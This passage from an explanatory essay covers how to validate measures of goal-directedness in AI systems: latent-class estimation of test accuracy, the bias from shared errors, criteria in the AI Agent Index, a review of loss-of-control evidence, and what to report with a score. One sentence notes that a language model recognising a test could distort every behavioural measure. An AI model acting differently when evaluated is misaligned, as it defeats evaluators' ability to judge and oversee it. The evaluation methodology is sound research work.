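Whether this can work depends partly on whether the data supply at least as many independent figures as there are unknowns. With two yes-or-no tests in one group of patients, there are five unknowns: the share of patients who have the disease, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The tests can produce four patterns of results (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent figures.

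| Design | Unknowns | Independent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one group | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two groups with different rates of disease | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one group | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one group | 9 | 15 |

Besides needing enough figures, the basic method assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. Among patients who have the disease, one test's miss must not make another's more likely, and among healthy patients, one test's false alarm must not make another's more likely. The two-group design also assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups.

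Suppose researchers use three tests, A, B and C, to decide whether AI systems have a particular goal. To keep the mathematics short, assume that each test is as accurate for systems that have the goal as for those that don't. If test A is right with probability p_A and tests A and B agree in a share a_AB of cases, then independent errors imply

2a_AB − 1 = (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1)

The same holds for the other pairs. Writing m for 2a − 1 and combining the three equations gives

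2p_A − 1 = √(m_AB × m_AC / m_BC)

If all three tests are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, each pair agrees in 68% of cases. Every m is then 0.36, and the formula correctly gives 80% accuracy for each test.

Now suppose A and B rest on the same definition and always make the same mistakes. All three tests are still right 80% of the time, but A and B agree in every case, so m_AB = 1. The formula now gives an accuracy of 100% for A and B and only 68% for C, because it counts the mistakes that A and B share as errors by C, the independent test.

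MEG and GD could easily be A and B. Both compare the system's choices with those that would serve a goal the researcher chose, so a badly chosen goal can distort both. A language model that recognises a test could distort every behavioural measure at once. Internal measures may fail for other reasons, but a probe trained on labels based on behaviour will tend to repeat the errors in those labels.

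Statisticians can allow for errors that the tests share, but this adds unknowns, and three tests in one group yield only enough figures to estimate the unknowns already there. A fourth test would help, especially if it used a different kind of evidence. The four might be a score for ordinary behaviour, a devaluation test, an experiment that silences part of the network, and a record of what the model does over several weeks of real use.

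The calculation also can't identify what the tests have in common. Three tests of ability would agree very well, and the method would estimate how accurately they detect whatever they share. Researchers would still need an argument from outside the data to call it goal-directedness. The model fits the data equally well if we swap the labels "goal" and "no goal" and assume that every test is usually wrong. Doctors can rule out the swapped labels by assuming that their tests do better than chance, which is reasonable for a disease they have studied in other ways.

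### How researchers manage without a definition

People who need to classify AI agents now can't wait for a validated measure. For *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) catalogued 67 systems without choosing or proposing a definition of an agent. They looked loosely for four properties: working toward a goal without exact instructions, affecting the world directly, planning ahead, and goal-directedness, described as acting "as if in the pursuit of a particular objective".

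The next edition, by Staufer and colleagues, also declines to choose a definition but uses more concrete criteria. One is that an agent must pursue complex goals, which in practice means it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and work from a general task description. Systems also had to be publicly available and meet a threshold for importance, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. The edition indexed 30 systems. The drop from 67 reflects the stricter criteria and is not evidence that agents became rarer.

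This is a sensible way to build a catalogue because other people can apply the same rules. Staufer and colleagues had at least one further annotator review every entry and found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields. That figure measures the reliability of the annotations, not whether the rules identify goal-directed systems. Three tool calls show that a system can carry out several steps, but a system might make all three and still be easy to divert from its goal. Staufer and colleagues describe words such as "pursue" as shorthand for computational processes.

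*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) rated 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control. Three authors independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property, and would generalise to real use. They omitted the usual check against a validated standard because no such standard exists for these properties.

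Three of the 19 studies concern agency, which Uuk and colleagues take to include planning and pursuing goals. They judged that these studies provide only weak evidence of agency, and gave one their lowest mark for construct validity. Two of the three, both from METR, measured how well models complete technical tasks on their own. These results reflect ability at least as much as goals. None of the 19 studies got the top mark for generalising to real use.

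Uuk and colleagues' ratings have the same weakness as the measures they assess. The researchers acknowledge that validating their rules would require an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is, and that none exists. They therefore publish the rules and test how much their conclusions change under different thresholds. They judged that the evidence was against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Stricter scoring strengthened that conclusion, while more generous scoring could reverse it.

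### What to report with a score

The same openness would make scores for goal-directedness more useful. A bare "0.19" could describe a half-hearted mouse or a determined one with a cold. A reader needs at least the following:

| What to specify | Example: the mouse with a cold |
|---|---|
| The system and its boundary | The whole mouse, including its nose |
| The goal tested | Cheese (+1) rather than no cheese (−1) |
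| What the choices may depend on | The smell |
| The rival description | Choosing by coin toss |
| How the researchers measured ability | A separate test, in which the nose was right 80% of the time |
| The situations covered | Cheese equally often at either end, with no fan |
| The amount of data | 100 runs |

Even with 100 runs, estimates of both measures are imprecise. If the mouse reaches the cheese in 80 of 100 runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Its MEG given the location could then be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.33, and its GD, assuming perfect ability, from 0.44 to 0.76.

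For a language model, the report should also include the exact prompt, the tools and the program around the model, and any signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Researchers who tried several measures should publish all the results, including those that disagree. They should also say in advance which results would count as evidence against the system having the goal. Otherwise, someone could attribute any low score to poor ability, a badly chosen target or a competing goal, and no result could show that the system wasn't pursuing the goal.

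Cronbach and Meehl warn that a reader who rejects the theory behind a test can't rely on its author's validation and has to validate it again. Researchers can make revalidation easier by publishing the raw record. For the mouse, the record would include where the cheese was in each run, what the nose detected and which way the mouse went. From the same hundred runs, one reader could calculate MEG given the cheese's location, while another could define the mouse's ability by what its nose detects and calculate GD.
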